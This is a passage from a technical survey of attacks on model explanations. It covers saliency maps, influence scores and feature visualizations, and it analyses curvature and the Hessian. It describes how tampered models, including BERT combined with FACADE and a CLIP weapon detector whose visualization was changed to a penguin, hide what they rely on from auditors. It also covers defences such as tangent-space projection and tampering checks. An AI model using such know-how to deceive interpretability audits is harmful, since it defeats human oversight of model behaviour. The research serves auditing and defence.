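The altered model's gradient is correct. The score would change by a large amount if someone's taxes changed while their income stayed the same, but no such applicant exists. Gradient times input has the same problem. For an applicant with an income of 1, it attributes 400.1 to income and $-400$ to taxes. These add up to the original 0.1, so an auditor who knew how the two features were related could detect the manipulation. The relations between the pixels of an image are much harder to identify.

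### When the data lie on a curved surface

Real data rarely lie on a plane, but Anders and colleagues prove a more general theorem for data on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional input space. For any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient map matches the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The outputs on the manifold fix the $d$ components of the gradient along it, but the other $D-d$ components can take any value.

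The bound is less strict than it looks, because the proof rescales the maps so that no score exceeds 0.5. If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, lay on a 30-dimensional manifold, the theorem would allow a typical error of about 0.1 per value, which could obscure a map made up mostly of small scores. An attacker can change the map more by making the free components so large that the fixed ones hardly affect its appearance, as the bank did with its factor of 1,000.

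On a curved manifold, the added function has to curve with the data. For data on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, one can add $\tfrac{k}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$, which shifts the gradient by $k(x_1, x_2)$. This function is curved, but its level set through the data is the circle itself, which has a curvature of 1 regardless of $k$. Increasing $k$ therefore moves the explanation further without changing the level set's curvature.

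### Drawing a "42" on every map

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues couldn't write down the altered model directly, so they trained one to keep the original outputs while producing a chosen explanation map. They used the number 42 as the target map and tested the method on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. On test images, the structural similarity between the altered maps and the target was about 0.8. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the class probabilities had a mean squared error of about 0.001. A single altered model manipulated the maps from plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

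The proposed defence, tangent-space projection, keeps only the part of the explanation that lies along the data manifold. Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same projected gradient. In the loan example, projection makes gender the dominant feature again for both the original and the altered model.

Projection also tests the explanation for why the attack works. If the attack mostly changed the free components, projection should undo it. It largely did, as the projected maps of the original and altered image models looked very similar. An explanation based on curvature along the data would not predict this result.

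Anders and colleagues then trained models specifically to manipulate the projected maps, with much less success. Part of this robustness may come from the choice of target, though. A projected map can contain only patterns that resemble small changes to real images, and a large "42" across a shirt may not be one of them, no matter how the model is trained.

The defence requires estimating the manifold. For digits and clothing, they fitted a plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for that, so they trained another network to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They say that doing this for ImageNet would be difficult and require a lot of computation. Projection also hides how the model would respond to inputs away from the data. If attackers can supply such inputs, an auditor may want to know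 how the model responds to them.

### The same term in every logit

A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same linear function $c\cdot x$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{c\cdot x}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every possible input, not only for real data, but the gradient of every logit shifts by $c$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that any function can replace $c\cdot x$, so the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything.

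If two classes have logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first logit from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$, although $x_2$ still has no effect on either probability. The Hessian of each logit is again zero before and after the change.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier, by adding the same term to every logit. The term depends only on activations for the top left corner of the image. Heatmaps computed from the logits then highlighted that corner, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. They present only a few examples, but the predictions are always identical because adding the same term to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Further training wouldn't remove the term, because it has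 no effect on the loss.

Explaining probabilities instead of logits would, in principle, easily close this loophole, but Anders and colleagues note that researchers usually compute maps from the logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between the two, and that gradient-based methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits. The gradients of probabilities also almost vanish when the model is very confident. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because the common term cancels and the difference doesn't level off as a probability does.

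### When the outputs must also match off the data

Srinivas and Fleuret give another example that works even for gradients of the loss, which the softmax trick can't change. They add a fine ripple to the loss, like the earlier $0.01\sin(500y)$, so this example does need curvature.

A short calculation shows why. Let $h$ be the difference between two models' outputs, and suppose that $|h|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere near an input where the two gradients differ by a vector of length $s$. If no second derivative of $h$ exceeds $M$, then moving a distance $s/M$ along that vector raises $h$ by at least $s^2/2M$, and moving the same distance the other way lowers it by at least as much. The total change can't exceed $2\varepsilon$, so

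$$M \ge \frac{s^2}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $s = 5$, the second derivative must reach at least 1,250. The ripple, which has the same $\varepsilon$ and $s$, reaches 2,500.

An attacker therefore needs high curvature only if someone checks the outputs in every direction around each input. The bank doesn't need it because nobody tests applicants whose taxes don't match their income. Lerma and Lucas don't need it because they explained the logits but held different outputs fixed.

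### Why ordinary gradients still look sensible

The saliency maps of ordinary networks look sensible even though training leaves so much of the gradient free. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because each logit also behaves like a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient then highlights changes that would make the image more typical, even though classification alone doesn't require this.

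They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by training one ResNet-18 whose logits matched the distribution of real images better and another whose logits matched it worse. They then replaced the pixels that each saliency map ranked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. The better-matched network's maps identified unimportant pixels more reliably than an ordinary network's, and the worse-matched network's maps were the least reliable. Penalising the length of the gradient also improved the maps.

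The experiment doesn't separate this idea from the curvature account. Srinivas and Fleuret made the match worse by training the network to increase the trace of its input Hessian (the sum of the diagonal entries), which also changed the curvature. The experiment does suggest that the free components of an ordinary network's gradient already follow some pattern, and that an attacker replaces it.

### Hiding what a language model relies on

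*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) combines BERT with a smaller network called FACADE. FACADE rates all answers almost equally, so it hardly affects the predictions, but it has very large gradients at irrelevant words. The combined model therefore predicts like BERT but has gradients like FACADE's. Its predictions matched BERT's 99% of the time when classifying the sentiment of sentences and 98% when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

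The table shows how often the first word of the text received the highest score, before and after the change.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 8.3% to 99.5% | 7.9% to 98.3% | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| whether a sentence follows | 0.6% to 98.3% | 1.1% to 97.1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| answering questions | 0.5% to 49.0% | 0.4% to 62.7% | 5.6% to 5.6% |
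| surgeon or physician | 5.8% to 97.4% | 6.4% to 87.9% | 1.0% to 2.9% |

In the surgeon-or-physician task, a model reads a biography and decides which of the two professions the person has. Wang and colleagues used training data that made the model rely heavily on gender. In the original model, gradient times input scored gender pronouns 15% above the average word. After they merged this model with a version of FACADE that highlights common words such as "the", the pronouns scored 56% below average. They had trained that version for the sentiment task and reused it unchanged.

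SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noise, which cancels fine ripples. It did not remove FACADE's gradient, so that gradient must stay fairly constant over the distance the noise covers.

Completeness explains why integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation. FACADE's output barely changes between the baseline and the actual text, so its scores must add up to a small number. This protection is incomplete because large scores of opposite sign can cancel, as income and taxes do in the loan example. When Wang and colleagues also trained BERT to have smaller gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 48% of the sentiment examples, but in only 6% of the sentence pairs.

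FACADE probably needs some curvature. Its output is nearly the same for different words, but its gradient at each word is large, so the gradient has to change somewhere between them unless it is perpendicular to all the differences between word vectors, which is unlikely for a large vocabulary. However, the curvature can lie in the gaps between words, where there is no real text, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure it.

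### Influence scores for a model that is not at its minimum

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, altered a model's weights to change its influence functions. They imagine a company that pays for training data according to influence, and a dishonest employee who wants particular examples to earn more. The employee leaves the data unchanged and computes the influence scores correctly, but on an altered model.

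The models were logistic regressions on ResNet-50 features. For each of 50 randomly chosen training images, Yadav and colleagues searched for nearby weights that would make that image the most influential.

| Data | Success with at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Best success rate | Accuracy lost at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
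| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

In a comparison experiment, training the model with extra weight on the target image never brought that image to first place, so the attack did more than make the model learn the target especially well. The attack was less reliable for scores computed with test images other than those used to design it.

The logits of these models are linear in the features, so their Hessians with respect to the features are zero. The network that produces the features stays fixed, so its curvature doesn't contribute. The freedom to change the model off the data manifold doesn't explain the result either. In a logistic regression, influence depends only on the labels, probabilities and features. The bank's trick changes none of these, so it would transform the saliency map but leave the influence scores (computed with a little damping) unchanged.

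The attack works because keeping accuracy within 3 points is a much looser condition than keeping the outputs fixed. Yadav and colleagues illustrate this with a second attack, which multiplies all the weights of a two-class model by a positive number. This changes the probabilities but no predicted labels. Suppose the model classifies two training examples correctly, with scores of 1 and 3. The prediction errors are 0.269 and 0.047, a ratio of about 6. Doubling the weights doubles the scores and raises the ratio to about 48. Since influence is proportional to the prediction error, the ranking can change even though every label stays the same.

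They used this scaling to attack a procedure that reweights training data by influence so that a later model is fairer. The attack made the later models less fair on three standard datasets about income, credit and criminal justice. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions differed by up to 16%, while accuracy stayed similar.

Some examples can't be moved to the top of the influence ranking. Yadav and colleagues prove that for any rank $k$, there are training data, test data and a target example for which no logistic regression model puts the target among the $k$ most influential. For instance, an example whose features are all zero has zero influence in every model without a constant term, so it can't rank above $k$ examples whose influence is always positive. They don't prove that such examples are common.

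The influence formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, and the altered models generally aren't. Their scores therefore no longer estimate what retraining would do, unlike the manipulated scores in the earlier logistic example. Yadav and colleagues recommend testing whether the model is at a minimum. This test should be very effective for a logistic regression with weight decay, because the loss has only one minimum. A deep network's loss can have many, and an attacker might find one that gives the scores they want. Yadav and colleagues also suggest cryptographic proofs that training was honest.

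### Pictures of what a neuron detects

To make a feature visualization, researchers either pick the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly or generate an image by following the neuron's input gradient uphill from random noise. Feature visualizations aren't attributions, but the generated ones depend on gradients far from real photographs, so they are a good test of what can be done by changing the model's behavior away from the data.

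Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave the classifier Inception-V1 a component that distinguishes photographs from generated images with 99.5% accuracy. Each altered neuron responds normally to photographs and differently to generated images. This let the researchers make the neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa or swap them between neurons, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50 almost the same visualization without changing accuracy.

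They also found a related problem in an unaltered Inception-V1. Throughout the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for a class's generated image were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of other classes were. Generated images may therefore be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs even when nobody has tampered with it.

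Geirhos and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest points of a function generally don't allow anyone to predict its other values, even if the function is linear. A variation on one of their examples uses two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1(1-x_2), \qquad f'(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9(1-x_2).$$

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$, but at $(1,1)$ $f$ is 0.9 and $f'$ is 0.1. So a visualization can fail to identify what a neuron does even when the neuron's function has no curvature. This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people shown real visualizations predict a neuron's preferences better than chance.

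Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed a neuron's visualization by retraining the network, without adding any components. After retraining, the neuron's activation forms a smooth hill in a region away from photographs, with a chosen image at its peak. This requires curvature, since a linear function has no peak in the middle of its domain. But the hill is quadratic, with the same moderate curvature throughout, and real inputs lie outside this region.

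Assault rifles were deliberately mislabelled as harmless in a weapon detector built on CLIP. Visualizing the model's "assault rifle" feature would have exposed this, but after the attack the visualization resembled a penguin. The feature still identified rifles perfectly, and the detector recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3% before the attack.

The attack worked better on larger networks. When Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 classifiers of different sizes, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost only 2 to 5. This is consistent with the attack using spare capacity, because a larger network can learn the false hill without disturbing its behaviour on real images.

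Choosing real photographs instead of generated ones removes the dependence on gradients, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet so that entirely different photographs activated its neurons most strongly, while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In another attack, they put goldfish among the top images of many neurons in one layer. This is possible because the network's outputs don't determine its hidden activations. For example, swapping two neurons and adjusting the next layer to match leaves every output unchanged. Nanfack and colleagues checked that their attacks did more than swap neurons in this way. Neither curvature nor the network's freedom to vary on inputs unlike the data explains the manipulation, since the explanation uses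 only activations on real images.

### Checking a model for tampering

Each attack leaves some traces, but an attacker can evade most checks. An auditor who inspects the network's structure can find the components that Geirhos and colleagues added. FACADE is harder to find, because an attacker can mix its weights with BERT's. Retraining the combined model might remove FACADE, but it would also change the model under audit, so a different explanation afterwards wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the original one.

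Bareeva and colleagues recommend defending against *Gradient Slingshots* by looking at the real photographs that activate a neuron most. For the weapon detector, about 91 of the top 100 images stayed the same after the attack and none showed a penguin, so the photographs still revealed what the feature detected.

This check fails if the attacker also changes the top photographs. The 2024 paper by Nanfack and colleagues, which introduced CircuitBreaker, describes an attack called ProxPulse that changes both kinds of visualization. It raises a neuron's activation throughout a small region around a target image, including the points where it is lowest. The attack therefore aims for a broad area of high activation, whereas an attack that relied on high curvature would be expected to aim for a sharp spike.

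Wang and colleagues recommend combining very different explanation methods, which makes deception harder. For example, FACADE doesn't affect methods that use only a model's outputs, although other attacks can fool those. It is unclear whether one altered model could fool every method.

### What remains of the curvature argument

| What the attacker changes | What stays the same | Role of curvature |
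|---|---|---|
| slope perpendicular to the data | outputs on real data | unnecessary if the data lie on a plane; otherwise follows the shape of the data |
| a common term in all logits | probabilities for every input | unnecessary |
| slope at words (FACADE) | nearly all predictions on real text | probably necessary, but only between words |
| weights of a logistic regression | accuracy, to within a few points | input curvature irrelevant |
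| generated visualizations | behaviour on photographs | useful for reaching a chosen image, but away from real data |
| most activating photographs | predictions, approximately | irrelevant |

None of this refutes the curvature argument that Dombrowski and colleagues made for input manipulation. Their theorem is about how one network's gradients differ between two inputs, while these attacks change the network and keep the input the same. Anders and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Dombrowski paper, make this distinction in their own paper.

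The possibility of changing the model limits what lowering curvature can achieve. A small Hessian guarantees that an explanation will stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly, but the explanation may still be misleading. The bank's altered model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same for every applicant. That gradient highlights income and taxes, and no change to an application will expose the role of gender.

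## Whether the three cases share one geometry

One matrix of second derivatives describes how an input change affects saliency maps, neuron gradients and influence functions, with a different block for each. The network's curvature can contribute to all three blocks, but the block for influence functions also has a part that remains even when the model is linear.

### One matrix for all three scores

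Let $F(x, e, \theta)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ when we add a vector $e$ to the activations of one chosen layer. When $e = 0$, $F$ is the ordinary decision function. Including $e$ lets us differentiate with respect to that layer's activations while holding the input fixed.

Subscripts denote derivatives, so $F_x$ is the saliency gradient, $F_e$ the neuron gradient and $F_\theta$ the parameter gradient. The second derivatives form the matrix

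$$\begin{pmatrix} F_{xx} & F_{xe} & F_{x\theta}\\ F_{ex} & F_{ee} & F_{e\theta}\\ F_{\theta x} & F_{\theta e} & F_{\theta\theta}\end{pmatrix}.$$

A small input change $\delta$ changes the gradients with respect to $x$, $e$ and $\theta$ by about $F_{xx}\delta$, $F_{ex}\delta$ and $F_{\theta x}\delta$. Only the left-hand column of the Hessian matters, because the attacker changes only $x$.

| Attribution | Block that governs steering by input change | What else affects the change |
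|---|---|---|
| saliency map | $F_{xx}$, the input Hessian | the gradient's length, if the map is normalised |
| neuron gradient | $F_{ex}$, which equals $H_{aa}J$ if no signal bypasses the layer | the neuron's activation, if the score multiplies by it |
| influence function | $F_{\theta x}$, the mixed derivative in parameters and input | $H_\theta^{-1}u_z$, the inverse parameter Hessian times the training example's gradient |

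Influence functions use the gradient of the loss rather than of the output. But in a two-class model, the loss gradient is $F_\theta$ times a factor that stays the same as long as the output does.

The matrix is symmetric, so $F_{x\theta}$ is the transpose of $F_{\theta x}$. $F_{x\theta}$ determines how a small change to the weights alters the saliency map. Steering influence scores through the input therefore depends on the same second derivatives as steering saliency maps through the weights, which helps explain why both can work on models with no curvature.

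### One layer, three gradients

Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx$ and the rest of the network turns $z$ into the output $\varphi(z)$. Let $\varphi'$ and $\varphi''$ be the gradient and Hessian of $\varphi$ with respect to $z$. The neuron gradient is $\varphi'$, the saliency gradient is $W^\top\varphi'$, and the gradient with respect to the weights $W$ is the matrix $\varphi' x^\top$.

An input change $\delta$ moves $z$ by $W\delta$, which changes the neuron gradient by about $q = \varphi'' W\delta$. To first order, the three changes are

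$$\begin{aligned}
\text{saliency gradient:}&\quad W^\top q = W^\top\varphi''W\,\delta\\
\text{neuron gradient:}&\quad q = \varphi''W\,\delta\\
\text{weight gradient:}&\quad q\,x^\top + \varphi'\,\delta^\top
\end{aligned}$$

The vector $q$ appears in every line, so the curvature of $\varphi$ can be a common cause. But the weight gradient also changes by $\varphi'\delta^\top$, which contains no second derivative of $\varphi$. Ghorbani and colleagues left this product term out of their analysis of influence functions.

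Three small networks show how the gradients can move together or separately. The output is 1 before and after each move.

| Network | Input moves | Saliency gradient turns | Neuron gradient turns | Weight gradient turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = x$, $\varphi = z_1^2+z_2^2$ | $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| $z = x$, $\varphi = z_1+z_2$ | $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| $z = (x_1,x_1,x_2)$, $\varphi = z_3+\tfrac12z_1^2-\tfrac12z_2^2$ | $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ | 0° | 55° | 66° |

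The network with $\varphi = z_1^2+z_2^2$ is the circle example again, and it behaves as the curvature account suggests. The network with $\varphi = z_1+z_2$ is linear, so only the product term is left.

In the network with three neurons, two neurons receive the same signal and their curvatures cancel. The output is $x_2$, whose input Hessian is zero. Yet the neuron gradient changes from $(0,0,1)$ to $(1,-1,1)$, and gradient times activation changes in exactly the same way. The first two neurons, which had scores of zero, now have scores as large in magnitude as the third's.

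### Consequences for the strong and weak forms

The linear network and the three-neuron network have no input curvature, so both are counterexamples to the strong form, the claim that input curvature explains all three kinds of manipulation. The strong form might still hold roughly for trained networks, if those with high input curvature also tend to have large values in the other blocks. Experiments would be needed to test this.

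The weak form holds, since some second derivative is responsible in every case, but it is too broad. The function $wx$, with one weight and one input, is linear in $x$ and in $w$ separately, yet its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. One could call this curvature in the joint space of inputs and weights, but every network that multiplies weights by inputs has it, and no smoothing would remove it.

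It is more useful to ask how much of the change in an influence score comes from the curvature term $q\,x^\top$ and how much from the product term $\varphi'\delta^\top$. Suppose an attack shifts every pixel by 8 intensity steps in an image whose typical pixel value is 128, and changes the neuron gradient by a vector as long as the gradient itself. In a fully connected first layer, the curvature term is then about $128/8 = 16$ times as large as the product term. So if later layers are curved enough to make neuron gradients easy to steer, curvature could be the main reason that influence scores over early weights change too. The inverse Hessian could reverse this by magnifying changes in flat directions.

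The last layer is different because its weights multiply the features directly, so to first order there is no curvature term. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence scores for that layer only, so the best-known evidence that influence functions can be manipulated comes from the setting where, by this analysis, curvature matters least.

### High curvature has no fixed meaning inside a network

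Another problem with comparing the blocks is that the size of a derivative with respect to activations or parameters depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its activation by $\lambda$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ cancels the effect, so the network computes the same function. Each hidden neuron can have its own $\lambda$ (*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, 2026).

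The simplest case is $f(x) = u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $x = 1$. The table gives the parameter Hessian of half the squared error on one training example that the network fits perfectly.

| | $w = 1$, $u = 1$ | $w = 10$, $u = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| output | 1 | 1 |
| gradient with respect to the input | 1 | 1 |
| activation | 1 | 10 |
| gradient with respect to the activation | 1 | 0.1 |
| gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |
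| gradient with respect to $(w, u)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.1, 10)$ |
| largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |

The parameter Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 50 times as large, although the function has not changed. If later layers are curved, their Hessian with respect to this activation falls to a hundredth of its value.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this freedom to rescale to challenge a popular theory that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region of the loss. It showed that a ReLU network has equivalent versions in arbitrarily sharp regions, so most definitions of flatness can't explain generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance under such rescaling as necessary but not sufficient for a measure of sharpness. The same objection applies to any claim that scores are easy to manipulate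 because the parameter Hessian is large or the activations are highly curved.

### Which attributions survive rescaling

Saliency maps, integrated gradients and level-set curvature survive, because they depend only on the function from input to output.

Raw neuron gradients don't share a geometry with the other two cases. If two neurons have gradients of 0.5 and 0.3, rescaling the first neuron by 10 reduces its gradient to 0.05 and reverses the ranking. Anyone with access to the weights can do this without training and without changing the output for any input, so it may be the easiest model manipulation in the literature on explanations.

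This rescaling doesn't change gradient times activation, because the activation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. It also doesn't change attribution patching, the kernel score $|w\,\partial f/\partial w|$, or Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which compares the quadratic error term with the original estimate. It can change their measurements of raw network curvature. The language models they tested mostly use smooth activation functions, which rule out the exact ReLU rescaling, but an attention head applies two matrices in succession to the information it passes on, and one can rescale those in the same way.

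Rescaling also wouldn't change influence functions computed with an exact inverse Hessian, because its effects on the gradients and the Hessian cancel. But the same symmetry means that the Hessian has no exact inverse. In the one-unit network, moving $(w,u)$ slightly in the direction $(w,-u)$ leaves the function unchanged to first order, so a training loss at a perfect fit is flat in that direction and the Hessian is singular. One remedy is to ignore these directions, which is harmless because no example's gradient has a component along them. The more common remedy is damping, which isn't invariant to rescaling. With damping of 2, the score in the one-unit network is half its undamped value before rescaling and 98% of it afterwards. In a larger network, rescaling one neuron could nearly double the scores of the training examples that act through it, relative to the rest. A plain dot product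 of training and test gradients, with no Hessian, is even more sensitive, and the same rescaling of the one-unit network would increase it 50-fold.

### A scale from perception

This is less of a problem for the input, because people can see changes to it. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides the level-set curvature by 255 but multiplies the length of any perturbation by 255, so their product, which limits how far the gradient can turn, stays the same. Human perception sets the relevant distance, so curvature counts as high if it can turn the gradient substantially before the change becomes visible.

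Activations and parameters aren't visible, so the natural way to give them a scale is to follow the effects of a barely visible input change. The blocks $F_{ex}$ and $F_{\theta x}$ do this, since both start from an input change. If we rescale a neuron by a factor of 10, $F_{ex}$ and the neuron gradient both shrink to a tenth, so the gradient's relative change stays the same. The activation Hessian alone doesn't have this property.

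Li and colleagues choose a scale in another way, by defining distance from the inverse feature covariance, $Q^{-1}$. This distance depends only slightly on the units of the features, through the small constant they add to $Q$. They report that switching to it lowers the worst-case sensitivity of the scores 76-fold, from $7.71\times10^7$ to $1.01\times10^6$. But the two numbers measure change per unit of different distances. Multiplying every feature by 10 would reduce the ratio to about 7.6 without changing any score, so the ratio is a poor measure of how robust the scores are.

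Their distance also gives the least assurance for the inputs an attacker would want to use. An input with features in a nearly flat direction has a very large influence on itself, which widens the range of scores that their method must allow. To prevent this, they cap each test input's influence on itself at twice the largest value in the training set. They call the cap conservative, but it makes the range narrower than their theorem requires.

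### Does low parameter curvature imply low input curvature?

If two blocks rise and fall together in trained networks, the strong form could still be a good approximation. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue for such a link between the parameter Hessian and the input Hessian. Stochastic gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters is below roughly $2/\eta$, so a high learning rate steers training away from sharply curved regions.

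To get from parameters to inputs, they use an inequality from earlier work. For a single output and a single example it has the form

$$c\,\|F_x\|^2 \le \|F_\theta\|^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and activations. If $c$ doesn't fall, a smaller parameter gradient forces a smaller input gradient.

The one-unit network shows why the condition on $c$ matters. In that network, $c = 1/w^2 + 1/u^2$ and $F_x$ is always 1. Both sides of the inequality equal 2 before the rescaling and 100.01 after it, and the entire change comes from $c$. Parameter curvature alone therefore gives no information about the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, and found that $c$ rose in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

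The inequality also concerns the length of gradients, not how fast they change direction. The step from there to curvature approximates both Hessians with products of first derivatives, which leaves out the network's own curvature. In the single-layer notation, the approximation drops the terms in $\varphi''$, which are the ones all three attributions share.

### What the case for unified attribution claims

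In a 2025 position paper, Zhang and colleagues make the most explicit argument for treating the three attributions together. They group methods by technique and find counterparts across the three fields. Shapley values, which average an element's contribution over many combinations, exist for features, training examples and neurons. SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs, TRAK over retrained models, and causal tracing (a form of activation patching) over repeated corrupted runs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path between inputs, while TracIn, a data-attribution method, adds them up along the training path.

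They also list three shared problems. Attributions take a lot of computation, they can vary between runs with different random seeds, and researchers have no reliable way to tell which ones are right. They trace the variation to random sampling, randomness in training and arbitrary settings such as the amount of damping.

They mention that gradient results can lack robustness, but they don't attribute this to curvature or claim that manipulation has a shared cause. Variation between random seeds is a different problem from manipulation, since a plain saliency map of a fixed network is the same on every run and still easy to manipulate. They also acknowledge that the three fields compute gradients for different purposes.

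Ghorbani and colleagues come closer to claiming a common cause, because they attribute attacks on both saliency maps and influence functions to bends in the decision boundary. But they attacked the two on different networks, so their results can't show whether a network with fragile saliency maps also has fragile influence scores. Dombrowski and colleagues suggested extending their theory to methods such as LRP, but did not suggest extending it to neurons or training examples.

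The shared techniques are still useful for research on manipulation. For example, Zhang and colleagues proposed that component attribution could borrow the Hessian from the other two fields, and Zhang and Wang's correction now uses it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would attack all three attributions on the same images, using networks that differ in little besides input curvature, and check whether all three become harder to manipulate as curvature falls. No one appears to have published such an experiment, although its components already exist. A good version would need the following.

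All the networks should have the same architecture, training data and accuracy, and use smooth activations so that every block is well defined. The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues and the low-curvature layers of Srinivas and colleagues could both produce such networks. Using both methods, with several random seeds for each, would help show whether curvature itself matters or only a side effect of one method. The researchers should also match, or at least record, the length of the input gradient and the sensitivity of the hidden features to the pixels, because both affect steering but neither is a measure of curvature.

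Each attack should have the same limit on pixel changes, run for the same number of steps, and keep every class probability within, say, 0.001 of its original value. If the influence attack only had to preserve the label, as in the original flower experiment, it would have more freedom than the saliency attack.

For neurons, the score that rescaling leaves unchanged is gradient times activation at a middle layer. For training examples, it is an influence function that leaves out the directions that symmetry makes flat, computed once for the last layer and once for all layers.

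The blocks can be measured directly with little compute. For a perturbation $\delta$, one computes the number $\delta\cdot F_x$ and differentiates it with respect to $x$, $e$ and $\theta$. Because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, the results are $F_{xx}\delta$, $F_{ex}\delta$ and $F_{\theta x}\delta$. One extra backward pass is therefore enough to predict how far all three gradients will move, and the attacks would show whether the predictions hold for larger steps.

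The two accounts imply different results when input curvature falls.

| Attribution under attack | If input curvature is the shared cause | If each block matters separately |
|---|---|---|
| saliency map | harder to steer | harder to steer |
| gradient times activation | harder to steer | depends on the later layers and on how far the activations move |
| influence, all layers | harder to steer | somewhat harder, if the curvature term is large |
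| influence, last layer | harder to steer | little change, if feature sensitivity and flat directions stay the same |

The last-layer influence scores provide the strongest test of the first-order analysis. If they became much harder to steer in low-curvature networks with equally sensitive features and equally flat directions, the analysis would be missing something important.

Another useful test would be whether an attack on one attribution also affects the other. If a perturbation designed to change the saliency map also reorders the training examples, and does so more than a random perturbation of the same size, the two attributions share vulnerable directions in that network. Such an overlap would be less likely if the causes were separate, but it would not prove that curvature is the cause.

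### The closest existing experiment

Mehrpanah and colleagues have run part of this test. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNette in several ways, stopped each run at a chosen training loss, and attacked the resulting explanations. They measured sensitivity as the distance between the normalised maps before and after the attack, minus a penalty for changing the output.

| Training | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, transformer | Accuracy, transformer |
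|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| high learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| penalty on gradient length | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |

If the penalty is negligible, 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. Changing the learning rate alone thus made the ResNet's saliency gradients much more stable, without extra computation.

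The attack was fairly weak, though. The perturbation could have a length of at most 1 over all 150,528 standardised pixel values, so a typical value changed by much less than one intensity step. The output was only weakly constrained, because the penalty had a weight of 0.0001 and changing the log-probabilities by a distance of 10 would have added only 0.001 to the loss. The attack also used the ReLU networks directly, without a smooth copy, so it had no information about nearby kinks. The networks with stable maps were also 6 percentage points more accurate, so they may have learned different features.

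The result on attention maps is the most informative for the shared-cause question. The training methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise attention maps in the same kind of transformer, and sometimes made them less stable. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the standard softmax attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to 1, a high learning rate did make the attention maps more stable, though this depended heavily on the activation function. Attention maps aren't gradients, so this doesn't test the three blocks, but it does show that two explanations of one prediction can respond differently to the same change in training. Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't attack neuron gradients or influence functions.
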